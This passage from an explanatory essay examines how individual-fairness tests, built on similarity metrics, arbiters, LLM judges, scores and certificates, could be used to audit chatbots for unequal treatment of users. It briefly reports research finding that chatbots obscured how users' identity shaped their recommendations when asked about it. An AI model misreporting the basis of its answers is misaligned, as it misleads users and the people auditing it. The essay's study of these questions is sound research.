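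If the chatbot also says "take it" to the pregnant user with probability 0.95, her distance from the comparison user is 0 and the pair passes. This is the most dangerous advice in the example, and no choice of d could make that pair fail, because the condition never requires a chatbot to treat unlike users differently. A tester could add a minimum distance, ℓ(x, y), and require that

ℓ(x, y) ≤ D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

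But a chatbot that told the pregnant user to take ibuprofen and the comparison user to avoid it would satisfy any minimum difference required between the responses. The tester has to check separately whether the advice is right.

### Personalisation and user-chosen attributes

Users ask for some differences in responses, such as plain language for one and technical detail for another. Using separate distances for style and accuracy can allow for these differences. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to tailor responses to users' preferences without introducing harmful bias.

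Preferences that the chatbot has only guessed are harder to judge. OpenAI found that stories for users with female-sounding names more often had female protagonists, which some users might welcome and others might not. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots made racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their identity or only hinted at it. The chatbots also obscured the influence of users' identity when asked about it, so users could not easily tell whether a recommendation was based on their race or their own tastes.

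Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, offer a formal way to allow for preferences. In their example, three equally qualified students each want an interview with a different employer. The Lipschitz condition requires the students to have similar chances with each employer, so it forbids giving all three their first choice. The relaxed rule requires that, for every x and y, there is some distribution p such that

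- D(p, M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), and
- x likes M(x) at least as much as p.

When d is 0, p has to equal M(y), so the rule requires only that neither person prefers the other's outcome to their own. The students pass, as do two users who each get the reading level they wanted. The rule is less suitable for safety, because a pregnant user might prefer to hear that ibuprofen is harmless. The tester also has to know what people actually prefer, and inferring this from their demographic group reintroduces stereotypes.

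Dwork and colleagues suggested in 2011 that users could help define the metric, perhaps by choosing from a "menu of metrics" that each protect different attributes. They left open whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different people. If Ana wants the chatbot to ignore religion and Ben wants it to take religion into account, the distance between them has no obvious value. A tester could instead compare Ana with a copy of Ana who has a different religion, setting d to 0, and do the same for Ben with a larger d. The copy's chat history would have to change too, because other details in it can reveal religion (redundant encoding). Some facts may not belong on the menu, since a user who had the chatbot ignore her pregnancy could receive dangerous advice.

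Users may also care about who uses a fact about them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chats. They were generally more curious than distressed, and were uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them or didn't fit the use they expected. They were much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the chatbot's company using them. The sample is small, but a menu that listed only attributes wouldn't let users make this distinction. For example, someone might want their religion to count when they ask about working on Saturdays, but not to affect which adverts appear beside the answer.

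## Where a similarity metric could come from and who should set it

Someone has to do the difficult job of choosing and defending the distances in a table like the one for ibuprofen. Dwork and colleagues had in mind a regulator or a civil rights organisation, working in public. Ideally, the metric would capture the truth about who is similar to whom, but they would accept the best approximation that society can agree on. They did not trust the company that uses the classifier to choose the metric. This seems wise, because the company could set every distance to 1 and never violate the condition under total variation.

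### Borrowing a metric or building one

Many institutions already have a metric of some kind. Lenders use credit scores, and some colleges combine grades with test scores. Some colleges also add points to the test scores of applicants from disadvantaged groups, which amounts to adjusting the metric. But a borrowed metric keeps its faults. For example, a credit score may reflect past discrimination.

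When no metric exists, Dwork and colleagues think that machine learning could supply distances between members of the same group, but that comparing people from different groups may require human insight. Their first proposal, metric labelling, starts with a metric for the general population and matches each member of the protected group to a counterpart in that population, using what experts know about both groups. Suppose a college has a good metric for applicants from well-funded schools, and an expert decides that Maya, who has a B average from a school with no advanced courses, is the counterpart of Tom, who has an A average. Maya is then at distance 0 from Tom, and as far from everyone else as Tom is. The method needs only one match per person, but a bad match makes many distances wrong.

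Their second proposal is to ask a panel of experts for the distances between chosen pairs. Let d\* be the right metric, which nobody has written down. The experts can report d\*(x, y) for any pair, but their time is expensive, so the aim is to ask about a few pairs and calculate a metric d for all of them whose distortion is at most C:

max{ d(x, y)/d\*(x, y), d\*(x, y)/d(x, y) } ≤ C for all x and y.

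If a metric is accurate to within a factor of C = 2, a true distance of 0.2 could be estimated as anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. Dwork and colleagues left open how many questions it would take to build such a metric. Not having to ask about every pair could save many questions, since 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs.

A tester can allow for the distortion because the true distance, d\*, is never more than C × d. A response distance above C × d is therefore certainly a violation. If the calculated d is 0.2 and C is 2, a response distance of 0.5 is a violation, but 0.3 may or may not be. The bound allows no error when d\* is 0, because any nonzero d makes the ratio infinite. This matters for chatbots because the most useful pairs of prompts are those that deserve identical treatment.

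### Learning distances from an arbiter

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, gives a way to ask fewer difficult questions. The method relies on a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the task well enough to judge who is similar to whom, but doesn't have to explain why. Questions such as "Is Ana more like Ben or more like Carl?" are fairly easy. Questions such as "How far is Ana from Ben, from 0 to 1?" are hard to answer consistently, so the method uses as few of them as possible:

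1. Pick one person as the representative, r.
2. Use easy questions to sort everyone else by distance from r.
3. Ask for the numerical distances from r to the first and last people in the list. If these differ by more than a tolerance α, split the list in half and repeat the step for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that part of the list the same distance.
4. Estimate the distance between any two people, x and y, as |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

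For 1,000 people and a tolerance of 0.05, this takes about 10,000 easy questions and at most a few hundred hard ones. At ten seconds each, the easy questions alone would take about 28 hours.

Apart from rounding, the estimate in the last step can't exceed the true distance, because of the triangle inequality, but it can be far too low. If x and y are both 0.4 from r, the estimate is 0, although the true distance could be as high as 0.8. Ilvento therefore repeats the process with several representatives and keeps the largest estimate for each pair.

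Low estimates are safe for someone building a fair system, because a system that satisfies the smaller distances also satisfies the true ones. They are a problem for someone auditing a chatbot, because they turn permitted differences into violations. Fortunately, the arbiter's answers also give an upper limit:

|d(r, x) − d(r, y)| ≤ d(x, y) ≤ d(r, x) + d(r, y).

If r is 0.1 from x and 0.3 from y, the true distance between x and y is between 0.2 and 0.4. A response distance of 0.5 is a violation, and one of 0.15 is not. If the response distance is 0.3, the auditor has to ask the arbiter directly about x and y.

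Ilvento's main results assume either one arbiter or several who agree on everything, though another version allows small errors and lets arbiters call a comparison too close to decide. Ilvento expects disagreement in practice and would worry about any system that never encountered it. When arbiters strongly disagree, Ilvento wants them to discuss the case, hoping that people will find it easier to agree about two particular applicants than about fairness in general. Ilvento leaves the choice of arbiters to philosophy and public policy. If each arbiter's answers produce a separate set of estimates, a regulator can add or remove an arbiter later without starting again.

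### Averages over sets of pairs

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, use similarity scores for a small random sample of pairs instead of trying to learn the whole metric. A panel of experts might provide these scores. The sample can't guarantee the condition for every pair, because they assume nothing about the metric's structure and an unscored pair could therefore have any distance.

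Their alternative, metric multifairness, applies to sets of pairs. Let f(x) be the system's prediction for person x, from −1 to 1, and let τ be a small tolerance. For every set S in a chosen collection, the condition requires that

average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ.

If the collection had a separate set for each pair, this would be the Lipschitz condition with a tolerance. The sets may overlap, but each must contain at least a share γ of the pairs from which the sample comes. To test a chatbot, we can replace |f(x) − f(x′)| with the response distance D(M(x), M(x′)).

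Kim and colleagues prove that an algorithm can, with high probability, learn a predictor that satisfies the condition for every set in the collection and is nearly as accurate as the best such predictor of its type. The number of scored pairs it needs is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of sets, divided by γτ², so it grows slowly as sets are added. Suppose a chatbot tester wants to estimate the average of d in every set to within 0.1, with 95% confidence in all the estimates at once. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), 10 sets require about 300 scored pairs each, and 1,000 sets require about 530 each. If the smallest set contains a tenth of the sample, the tester needs roughly 3,000 pairs in total for 10 sets and 5,300 for 1,000.

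An average can hide violations, but less so when the pairs in a set are close together. If the average distance in S is at most ε, then the difference in treatment exceeds d by no more than (ε + τ)/p for at least a share 1 − p of the pairs. With ε = 0.01, τ = 0.04 and p = 0.25, at least three quarters of the pairs are no more than 0.2 over their limits. The guarantee is fairly weak, and the other quarter could be worse.

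Broad sets give even less protection. Suppose one group has better credit than another on average, and the average distance between their members is therefore large. A lender could satisfy the condition for the set of all pairs between the groups while favouring unqualified members of the first group over qualified members of the second. A set of only qualified pairs would expose this. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a rich collection of sets, such as every large enough set that a short combination of features can pick out. A tester of a benefits chatbot might include pairs of single parents who rent and write in different dialects, since the condition guarantees nothing for groups that no set picks out.

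### How far people agree

These methods work best if people give similar answers, and the type of question probably affects how often they do. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that experts find it very hard to judge how similar two people are, but much easier to judge whether they are equally deserving. Its method represents these judgments as a "fairness graph", which links people who deserve similar treatment.

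Dorner and colleagues asked the easier type of question: whether a moderator should treat two online comments alike. The majority votes reported earlier overstate how much the workers agreed. In the test with nine workers per pair, 94% to 98% of majority votes favoured equal treatment, but only 83% to 86% of individual answers did. In the random sample, which had five workers per pair, the figures were 78.8% and 70.9%. This implies that 11% to 15% of answers went against the majority in the first test, and between 8% and 25% in the second. All the workers had passed a screening test on pairs with fairly obvious answers, so a less selected group might disagree more.

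The workers could also answer that deleting one comment would be more justifiable than deleting the other. A similarity metric can't record this, because d(x, y) always equals d(y, x).

Two other studies used COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the US will reoffend. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), 43 undergraduates each saw 50 random pairs of defendants and marked the pairs they thought should receive the same prediction. They marked 1,432 of the 2,150 pairs, or about two thirds. The paper doesn't report how often students agreed on the same pair, but some students' choices were much harder to reconcile with accurate predictions than others'. The students had no stake in the outcome, and the researchers warn against using the results to change COMPAS.

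Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, asked 20 people who had served on juries to rate 200 defendants' risk of reoffending on a five-point scale. They derived metrics from the ratings, assuming that defendants with similar ratings were similar. The participants also said whether they would grant each defendant bail. On average, they granted it to 43.1% of the defendants they rated "likely" to reoffend and 18.9% of those they rated "extremely likely". Individual participants' rates for the "extremely likely" group ranged from 0% to 76.5%.

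This variation makes it hard to turn ratings into distances. The averages suggest a distance of about 0.24 between "likely" and "extremely likely", but someone who would refuse bail to both groups might set the distance at 0. The ratings are also predictions, not judgements about fairness. If participants overestimated the risk for Black defendants, that error would be built into the metric as if it were a real difference.

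These studies suggest that people can often agree on which pairs deserve equal treatment, at least by majority vote, but they provide little support for exact distances between 0 and 1. The circularity argument was also strongest for those distances. Moderating comments and predicting crime are very different from advising chatbot users, so the rates of agreement may not carry over.

### The objection from general-purpose use

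Anthis and colleagues, who see no metric that could reasonably cover all of a general-purpose model's populations and uses, add that a separate metric for each context would not settle the matter. It would still be undetermined how anyone could choose those metrics judiciously and guarantee them. They also expect the difficulty to remain even if measurement methods improve. (The paper's title refers to "impossibility", but the argument is not a mathematical proof, as the researchers acknowledge.)

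The number of contexts is certainly a problem. Fifty uses, 20 countries and the 28 pairs of the eight user facts discussed earlier would already make 28,000 combinations.

Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend context-specific evaluation, which adapts a fairness framework to one real use and the harms it could cause. This answers the first part of the objection for testers with a narrow question. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot gives similar claimants equally good benefits advice doesn't need a metric that also covers requests for fiction. However, a company that chose which uses to test could pick the ones where its chatbot does well.

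It is a weaker answer to the second part, because someone still has to choose the metric for each context. But nothing about lending determines the right metric either. Legislatures, courts and professional bodies often settle such questions, and they have already settled many of them for some uses. Benefits law, for example, lists the facts that affect a claim. No comparable authority decides whether a novelist should get a less conventional story than an accountant. Context-specific metrics are therefore most defensible in regulated areas and much less so for open-ended requests.

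Guaranteeing fairness is harder still because conversations move between contexts. Someone who asks about disability benefits may go on to ask which painkillers are safe, and the two questions need different metrics. A context-specific test can support the claim that a chatbot treated similar claimants similarly on the questions tested, but not that it is fair in general. Anthis and colleagues don't suggest that it could.

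### Using an LLM judge to set distances

A language model could answer Ilvento's 10,000 easy questions quickly. Anthis and colleagues see promise in automated evaluation because people can't manually test every use of a chatbot, but they mention the risk of "bias all the way down".

As with Whelan's metrics, a judge that shares the chatbot's bias can hide it. Suppose the right distance between two dialects is 0, but the judge puts it at 0.15 because it associates one dialect with less education. If the chatbot has the same association and its response distance is also 0.15, the pair passes. In general, if the judge's distance is d + b, where b is its error, the measured excess is

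D − (d + b) = (D − d) − b.

A positive b hides that much unfairness, and a negative b creates false violations. Random errors would largely cancel out over many pairs, but a shared bias would not. The risk of shared bias is probably greatest when the judge and the chatbot are the same model, which comes close to inferring the metric from the chatbot's behaviour. A judge from another company may still share the bias, because it may have learned from much of the same text.

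Eloundou and colleagues dealt with bias in their judge by hiding which group had received each response. This doesn't work for a judge that supplies the similarity metric d, because it has to see how the two users differ before it can decide whether the difference matters.

Ilvento suggests a check for human arbiters. An arbiter first says whether a sensitive feature should affect a judgement. If the answer is no, other arbiters judge the same case with the feature removed or changed. A tester could adapt this check to a language model by using a new conversation for each version. If the model answers that names are irrelevant, but the distance it gives between two claimants rises from 0.1 to 0.3 when one of them gets a different name, its distances are unreliable. The check can't detect the error if the model wrongly answers that names are relevant and gives distances consistent with that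 answer.

A human panel can also correct the judge's averages by scoring a random subset of the pairs. Suppose the judge's distances average 0.12 over 2,000 pairs, and on a random 200 of these they average 0.07 higher than the panel's. The corrected average is 0.05, with some sampling error. This correction is enough for the set averages that Kim and colleagues use, but it doesn't fix the distance for any particular pair. It also assumes the panel is right.

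### A procedure for benefits advice

Suppose a government agency deploys a chatbot that tells people which welfare benefits they can claim. The agency shouldn't set the metric, because larger distances would make its own chatbot look better. An independent regulator could set it as follows:

1. Choose the scored features, such as which benefits the chatbot names, whether it gives the deadline, and whether it refuses to answer.
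2. Collect real questions from the agency, remove identifying details, and make pairs by changing one fact at a time. Some changes should involve facts that the benefit rules ignore, such as a name or dialect, and others should involve facts that the rules use, such as savings. Add random pairs of real questions to catch differences that nobody thought of.
3. Use the law to set as many distances as possible.
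4. Ask a panel of benefits advisers, claimants and discrimination lawyers about the remaining pairs. Begin with whether two people should get the same advice, then ask which of two people is more similar to a third, and ask for numbers only where necessary.
5. Let the panel members discuss their disagreements, and record the lowest and highest distances that anyone still defends.
6. If there are too many pairs for the panel, use an LLM judge for the rest and correct its averages with the panel's answers.
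7. Publish the distances, the reasons for them, the panel's votes and a set of example pairs. Keep other pairs secret until after the test, so that the agency can't tune the chatbot to them.
8. Review the metric regularly and whenever the law changes, and let claimants challenge it.

The panel could follow the process in *EARN Fairness* (2024), in which people first give their preferences and reasons individually, then meet to negotiate a consensus. That process was for choosing among eight existing fairness metrics, so using it to set distances would be new. Dorner and colleagues also recommend reassessing the judgements periodically.

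Distances based on the law can look strange. If a benefit stops at £10,000 in savings, claimants with £9,990 and £10,010 need opposite answers about whether they qualify, so the distance d between them is 1. Claimants with £2,000 and £9,000 are both under the limit and might be at distance 0. In the lender example, the Lipschitz condition ruled out a similar cutoff because the two applicants were nearly the same for the purposes of the loan. Here the law makes a small difference in savings decisive, so a chatbot that gave similar answers on both sides of the cutoff would give some claimants wrong advice.

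Recording a range of distances lets the regulator separate clear violations from disputed ones. Suppose two claimants have the same circumstances, but one writes in fluent English and the other in halting English. The panel agrees that both should hear about the same benefits, so d is 0 for that feature. If the chatbot names the right benefit 90% of the time for the first claimant and 70% for the second, the response distance is 0.2, which is a clear violation if there are enough responses to rule out chance.

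Panel members might disagree about how much more often the chatbot should offer the second claimant an appointment with a human adviser, and set distances from 0.1 to 0.4. If the chatbot offers one to the first claimant 10% of the time and to the second 35% of the time, the response distance is 0.25. This falls within the panel's range, so the regulator should report the result as disputed. Dorner and colleagues mention a stricter option, requiring equal treatment whenever at least one participant thinks it necessary. Under a similar rule for distances, the regulator would use the lowest value, 0.1, and count the pair as a violation. This would let one panel member overrule everyone else, so the regulator should choose between the two rules before seeing the chatbot's results.

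## Turning the condition into a score

A system fails the Lipschitz condition if even one pair of prompts violates it. Chatbots can receive so many different prompts that every useful one would almost certainly fail a strict test. That result can't help anyone choose between two chatbots or tell whether an update has made one fairer. An evaluation needs a number that a tester can calculate from a sample of pairs.

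### Four scores and two models

Suppose a regulator has set d for four pairs of users, and a tester has measured the response distance D for each pair with two models:

| d | D for Model A | D for Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Model A exceeds the limit for two pairs, by 0.04 and 0.02. Model B exceeds it for one pair, by 0.25. Four simple scores disagree about which model is better:

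| Score | Calculation | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Share of pairs with D > d | 50% | 25% | B |
| Mean excess | Average of D − d, counting 0 for pairs that pass | 0.015 | 0.0625 | A |
| Largest excess | Largest value of D − d | 0.04 | 0.25 | A |
| Largest ratio | Largest value of D/d | 3.0 | 1.83 | B |

The largest ratio estimates the system's Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest L for which D ≤ L × d holds for every pair. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* uses the violation rate and the mean excess, which it calls "Bias". *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) describes an older measure related to the violation rate, which counts the similar pairs that receive the same classification.

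The right score depends on the harm. The violation rate, which measures how common breaches are, suits cases where any breach matters, such as a legal right to equal treatment. The mean excess suits harms that add up across users, such as slightly less useful answers. The largest excess suits severe harms that good treatment elsewhere can't make up for, such as dangerous medical advice. The largest ratio suits complaints about arbitrariness, because it is high when a system treats nearly identical people differently, even if the difference is small in absolute terms.

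If these four pairs were pairs of benefits claimants, and D were the difference in how often the chatbot named the right benefit, Model A would mostly be better for claimants. Its worst excess is 4 responses in 100, while Model B's is 25 in 100, which could cost some claimants a lot of money.

The averages also depend on how common each type of pair is. Suppose 90% of real pairs resemble the one with d = 0.02, 8% the one with d = 0.10, and 1% each of the other two. The mean excess is then 0.038 for Model A and 0.0025 for Model B, so B scores better. The largest excess doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on how often a pair occurs.

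Another common score, consistency, compares the prediction for each person with the average prediction for that person's nearest neighbours. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* uses five neighbours and acknowledges a concern that averaging may hide unfairness. For example, a loan applicant might have an approval chance of 0.5, while two neighbours have 0.1 and two have 0.9. The neighbours' average is also 0.5, so the applicant's consistency is perfect even though every neighbour's chance differs from the applicant's by 0.4.

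Reducing probabilities to yes-or-no labels can also hide differences. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* gives an example in which one person's predicted label matched those of all five nearest neighbours, but a score based on the underlying probabilities ranked that person among the worst 0.3% of cases.

### Scale and tolerance

D and d have no common unit. Under total variation, D is a difference between probabilities, while d expresses a judgement about people or prompts, so a distance of 0.3 set by a panel need not equal 30 percentage points. Someone therefore has to choose a constant c and require that D ≤ c × d. The original condition sets c to 1, and Whelan's constant C is the reciprocal of c.

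The choice of c can change which model looks fairer:

| c | Violation rate, A and B | Mean excess, A and B | Largest excess, A and B | Largest ratio, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100%, 100% | 0.1125, 0.19 | 0.20, 0.40 | 6.0, 3.67 |
| 0.9 | 75%, 100% | 0.0205, 0.088 | 0.042, 0.28 | 3.33, 2.04 |
| 1 | 50%, 25% | 0.015, 0.0625 | 0.04, 0.25 | 3.0, 1.83 |
| 2 | 25%, 0% | 0.005, 0 | 0.02, 0 | 1.5, 0.92 |

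Multiplying d by c divides both models' ratios by c, so the ranking by largest ratio is the same at every scale. The other three rankings can change. A does better on violation rate at c = 0.9, but B does better at c = 1. On both measures of excess, A does better until c reaches 1.75, and B does better after that. If one model's D is no larger than the other's for every pair, the models may tie, but their order can't reverse under any of the four scores.

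The problem doesn't arise for pairs with d = 0, because multiplying 0 by any constant gives 0, so the excess is D. This is another advantage of testing changes that should make no difference, such as a new name.

A tester who sets a separate tolerance from each model's own measurements may get a meaningless ranking. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, from June 2026, calls this "threshold confounding". The paper studies neural networks that predict several outcomes, such as a patient's risk of death and length of stay, from the same hospital records. Auditors often derive the tolerance from distances inside the network they are testing. On one dataset, MIMIC-III, this gave average tolerances from 0.275 to 0.416 across four training methods. A network with larger internal distances gets a looser tolerance, and therefore a lower mean excess, even if its predictions are no more alike.

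The proposed remedy is to choose one tolerance from reference data and use it for every model. On a second hospital dataset, eICU, switching to a shared tolerance of 0.06 moved one of seven methods from last place to first and another from sixth to third. The new order isn't very reliable either, because the top three methods had mean excesses of 0.300, 0.307 and 0.307, with standard deviations of 0.007 to 0.015 over three runs.

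These scores are also a poor measure of fairness to patients. The audit draws two patients at random and compares different types of prediction about them, such as one patient's risk of death and the network's confidence about the other's length of stay. There is no obvious reason for those numbers to be close. The point about tolerances is still valid, and it applies directly to chatbots. If d comes from the tested model's own embeddings, each model is judged by a different standard.

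The paper also proves that changing the tolerances can't change a model's mean excess by more than the average change in tolerance. Two models therefore keep their order if the gap between their mean excesses is larger than the sum of their average changes in tolerance. In our example, the gap is 0.0475 and the average d is 0.255, so the order is guaranteed for any c between about 0.91 and 1.09, though it actually holds up to 1.75.

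### Why small distances cause trouble

The largest ratio is unaffected by scale, but it is unreliable when d is close to 0. At d = 0, any difference between the responses makes the ratio infinite, and identical responses make it undefined. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* leaves out pairs of identical inputs and takes the 99th percentile of the ratios, which is more stable than the maximum. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, this ignores roughly the ten highest ratios, so a system can score below 1 even if nearly 1% of the pairs violate the condition. For a chatbot, leaving out every pair with d = 0 would also discard the most useful tests.

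Small positive values of d are a problem because the tester has only an estimate of D. In the earlier example with two equally likely interpretations, two sets of 100 responses to the same prompt differed by about 0.06 on average. If d were 0.02, chance alone would typically produce a ratio of about 3, the same as Model A's score.

The largest excess is also sensitive to chance. With 100 such pairs, all with a true distance of 0, the largest measured distance would average about 0.19. A same-prompt baseline therefore needs to take the largest distance over the same number of pairs. A tester can also collect fresh responses for the worst few pairs and report the second measurement, which isn't inflated by the selection of those pairs.

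For conventional classifiers, the largest ratio in a sample is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, because an untested pair might have a higher ratio. *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (2019) treats this bound as good enough for comparing models, and *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses finite samples in a similar way. But those classifiers return exact scores. A chatbot's largest measured ratio may be too low because the tester missed the worst pair, but it may also be too high because of sampling error.

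### What a random sample can show

No sample can prove that every pair passes, but it can put a limit on the share that fail. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, call a system approximately metric-fair if, for two individuals x and y drawn at random from the population,

P( D(M(x), M(y)) > d(x, y) + τ ) ≤ α.

Here τ is a small amount of slack (they write it as γ), and α is the share of pairs allowed to fail. Slack is useful for chatbots because no test can show that a distance is exactly 0. Slack can also change how models rank. With τ = 0.05, Model A has no violations and Model B still has a 25% violation rate, although B had the lower rate without slack.

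If a tester draws 300 independent pairs, measures D precisely, and finds no violations, the tester can be 95% confident that the true share of violations is below 1%. The pairs are independent only if nobody appears in more than one, so the test needs 600 people. Those 600 people could form 179,700 pairs, but using every pair would let one oddly treated person affect 599 results. Rothblum and Yona avoid this by using each individual in exactly one pair.

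They also prove that approximate fairness on a large enough training sample carries over to the wider population, provided the predictors are not too complex. Perfect fairness generally doesn't carry over.

Approximate fairness doesn't protect individuals or small groups. Suppose α is 1%, and a chatbot treats 0.5% of its users, or 5,000 in every million, unfairly compared with everyone else. The chance that a random pair contains exactly one of these users is 2 × 0.005 × 0.995, or just under 1%, so the chatbot passes.

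Most random pairs of prompts are unrelated, so d is 1 and they can't violate the condition under total variation. If this is true of 99% of pairs, every chatbot passes at α = 1%. The tester therefore has to sample close pairs, such as requests with one fact changed, and the result describes only pairs of that kind.

The score also goes out of date, because a company can update its chatbot the day after an audit. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method for auditing the group fairness of language models with few queries, and states that the method's bounds hold only for the chosen metric and distribution of inputs, at one point in time.

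### A hypothesis test for unfairness

Random sampling may miss rare violations. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, search for them instead:

1. Take a case x with a known right answer, and calculate the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction is.
2. Change x little by little in the direction that raises the loss, with a penalty for moving far from x under the similarity metric. Stop after a fixed time and call the new case x′.
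3. Divide the loss for x′ by the loss for x.
4. Average this ratio over n cases, then subtract 1.645 × s/√n to allow for sampling error, where s is the standard deviation of the ratios.
5. Conclude that the model is unfair if the result is above 1.25.

The limit of 1.25 comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. Maity and colleagues invert this fraction and allow the loss to rise to at most five fourths of its original value. With a large sample, the test wrongly rejects a model that meets this limit at most about 5% of the time.

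For example, suppose the average ratio over 400 cases is 1.40. If s is 1.2, the result is 1.40 − 0.10 = 1.30, and the tester concludes that the model is unfair. If s is 2.4, the result is 1.20, and the evidence is too weak for that conclusion.

Unlike the Lipschitz condition, this test accounts for direction, because it looks for similar people for whom the model does worse. But when the original loss is close to 0, the ratio varies a lot and the test is less likely to detect unfairness. Maity and colleagues therefore offer a version that divides the average error rate on the changed cases by the average error rate on the originals. If a model gets 10% of the originals and 14% of the changed cases wrong, the ratio is 1.4.

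The search isn't guaranteed to find the worst similar case, so passing is weaker evidence of fairness than failing is of unfairness. It also requires the model's gradients, which show how a tiny change in each input feature would affect the loss. Someone testing a commercial chatbot usually can't see these, and words can't change by tiny amounts. Many requests also have no right answer from which to calculate a loss. A chatbot tester can still use two parts of the method by fixing a tolerance in advance and calling the chatbot unfair only when the lower confidence limit exceeds it.

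### Certification of small networks

A certificate is a mathematical proof that covers every case in some region, including cases nobody tested. Wicker, Piratia and Weller, in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023), start with one person and the set of feature values that count as similar. They enclose this set in a box, which gives a range for each feature, and calculate the range of values that each layer of the network could produce. If the final range runs from 0.62 to 0.65, the predictions for any two people in the box differ by at most 0.03.

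Earlier certificates tried to cover every possible input, including the researchers' example of a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. Those methods could handle only a few dozen neurons, the basic units of a network. Wicker and colleagues instead certify an average over the observed population and any population close enough to it. Their method can train a network of 4,096 neurons in under an hour on a laptop.

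Even then, the certificate can be uninformative, and tightening it can reduce accuracy. One network, trained on US census data to predict income without using gender, was 82.0% accurate, but the certified limit on the difference between similar people's predictions was 1.000, the largest difference possible. The strictest training method lowered the limit to 0.042 and accuracy to 72.5%. A high limit doesn't prove that a network is unfair, because the boxes and ranges include combinations that can't occur, which makes the limit too loose, especially for larger networks.

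Wicker and colleagues note that deployed models may be larger than theirs. Chatbots raise other difficulties. The method needs the network's weights, which most companies keep secret. It also needs numerical features, so that similar people fill a region around a point. "Safe" and "not safe" can be close together in an embedding, and a region that contains both is useless. Finally, the method applies to one number from one network, but a chatbot produces sampled text from a system that may include a memory search and filters.

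A formula for the model's overall Lipschitz constant wouldn't solve this. Most language models use self-attention, which calculates how much each token influences the others. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible numerical inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the bound grows with the length of the text and the size of the numbers that represent it.

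*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) replies that this is not a significant limitation in practice because the set of real inputs is finite. A finite set ensures a finite constant, but the constant could be far too large to be useful. It is also hard to calculate. Jordan (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proves that even a rough approximation is computationally hard for a common type of network. The constant also concerns distances between numbers inside the model, which aren't distances between people in any sense relevant to fairness.

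A statistical certificate is more practical. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) samples sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group mentioned, checks each set of responses for bias, and calculates a confidence interval for the probability that a set is unbiased. If 190 of 200 sets pass, the 95% interval runs from about 91% to 98%. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights.

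The guarantee covers only the stated distribution of prompts and the kinds of bias its detector can recognise. The method also uses one response to each prompt, so a detector that reacts to any difference would count chance variation as bias. Greater access to the model doesn't remove the need for sampling. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that gives definite bounds for individual prompts but only statistical guarantees for a distribution of prompts.

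### Working backwards from the model

All of these methods require a metric first. In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) instead start with a given model, find the smallest metric under which it would pass, and then let people judge whether that metric is reasonable. They argue that judging a metric may be easier than constructing one.

They call a metric minimal if the model satisfies the Lipschitz condition under it, and no other metric in the same family does so with distances that are all as small or smaller. If the family includes every possible metric, there is exactly one minimal metric:

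d(x, y) = D(M(x), M(y)).

Every chatbot would pass if this metric were used as a fairness standard, but here it only describes what the model does. Because the metric is as complicated as the model, Yeom and Fredrikson look for minimal metrics from a simpler family in which each feature has a weight.

For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, the weights are the sizes of the coefficients. Suppose a hiring score rises by 0.05 for each year of experience and falls by 0.08 for a career gap. The minimal metric is then

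d(x, y) = 0.05 × (difference in years of experience) + 0.08 × (1 if only one applicant has a gap, otherwise 0).

Anyone can see that a career gap counts as much as 1.6 years of experience and object if that seems wrong. If the weight on race is 0, the model doesn't use race directly, though it may still use a proxy.

Neural networks rarely have such a simple minimal metric. Yeom and Fredrikson deal with this by adding random noise to a network's input many times and using the share of runs that give each answer. With the right noise, the altered network is guaranteed to be fair under a metric chosen in advance. This works for numerical features such as income, but there is no obvious way to add a small amount of noise to a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a user is pregnant.

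A tester can still report a chatbot's minimal metric for a few chosen changes. In the earlier ibuprofen example, the chatbot's response distances from the comparison user were:

| Fact that differs | Response distance |
|---|---|
| Dialect | 0.15 |
| Aged 75 | 0.35 |
| 30 weeks pregnant | 0 |

From the table, a panel could see at once that the distance for dialect is too large and that the distance for pregnancy is far too small, the latter being an error that the Lipschitz condition can't detect. The panel would still have to judge whether 0.35 is reasonable for age, but it wouldn't have to invent a number first.

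The figures have the same sampling error as any other estimate of D, and they may not be accurate when several facts change together. People who see the chatbot's distances first may also start to see them as normal. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking the panel which facts should matter, and roughly how much, before showing it the table.

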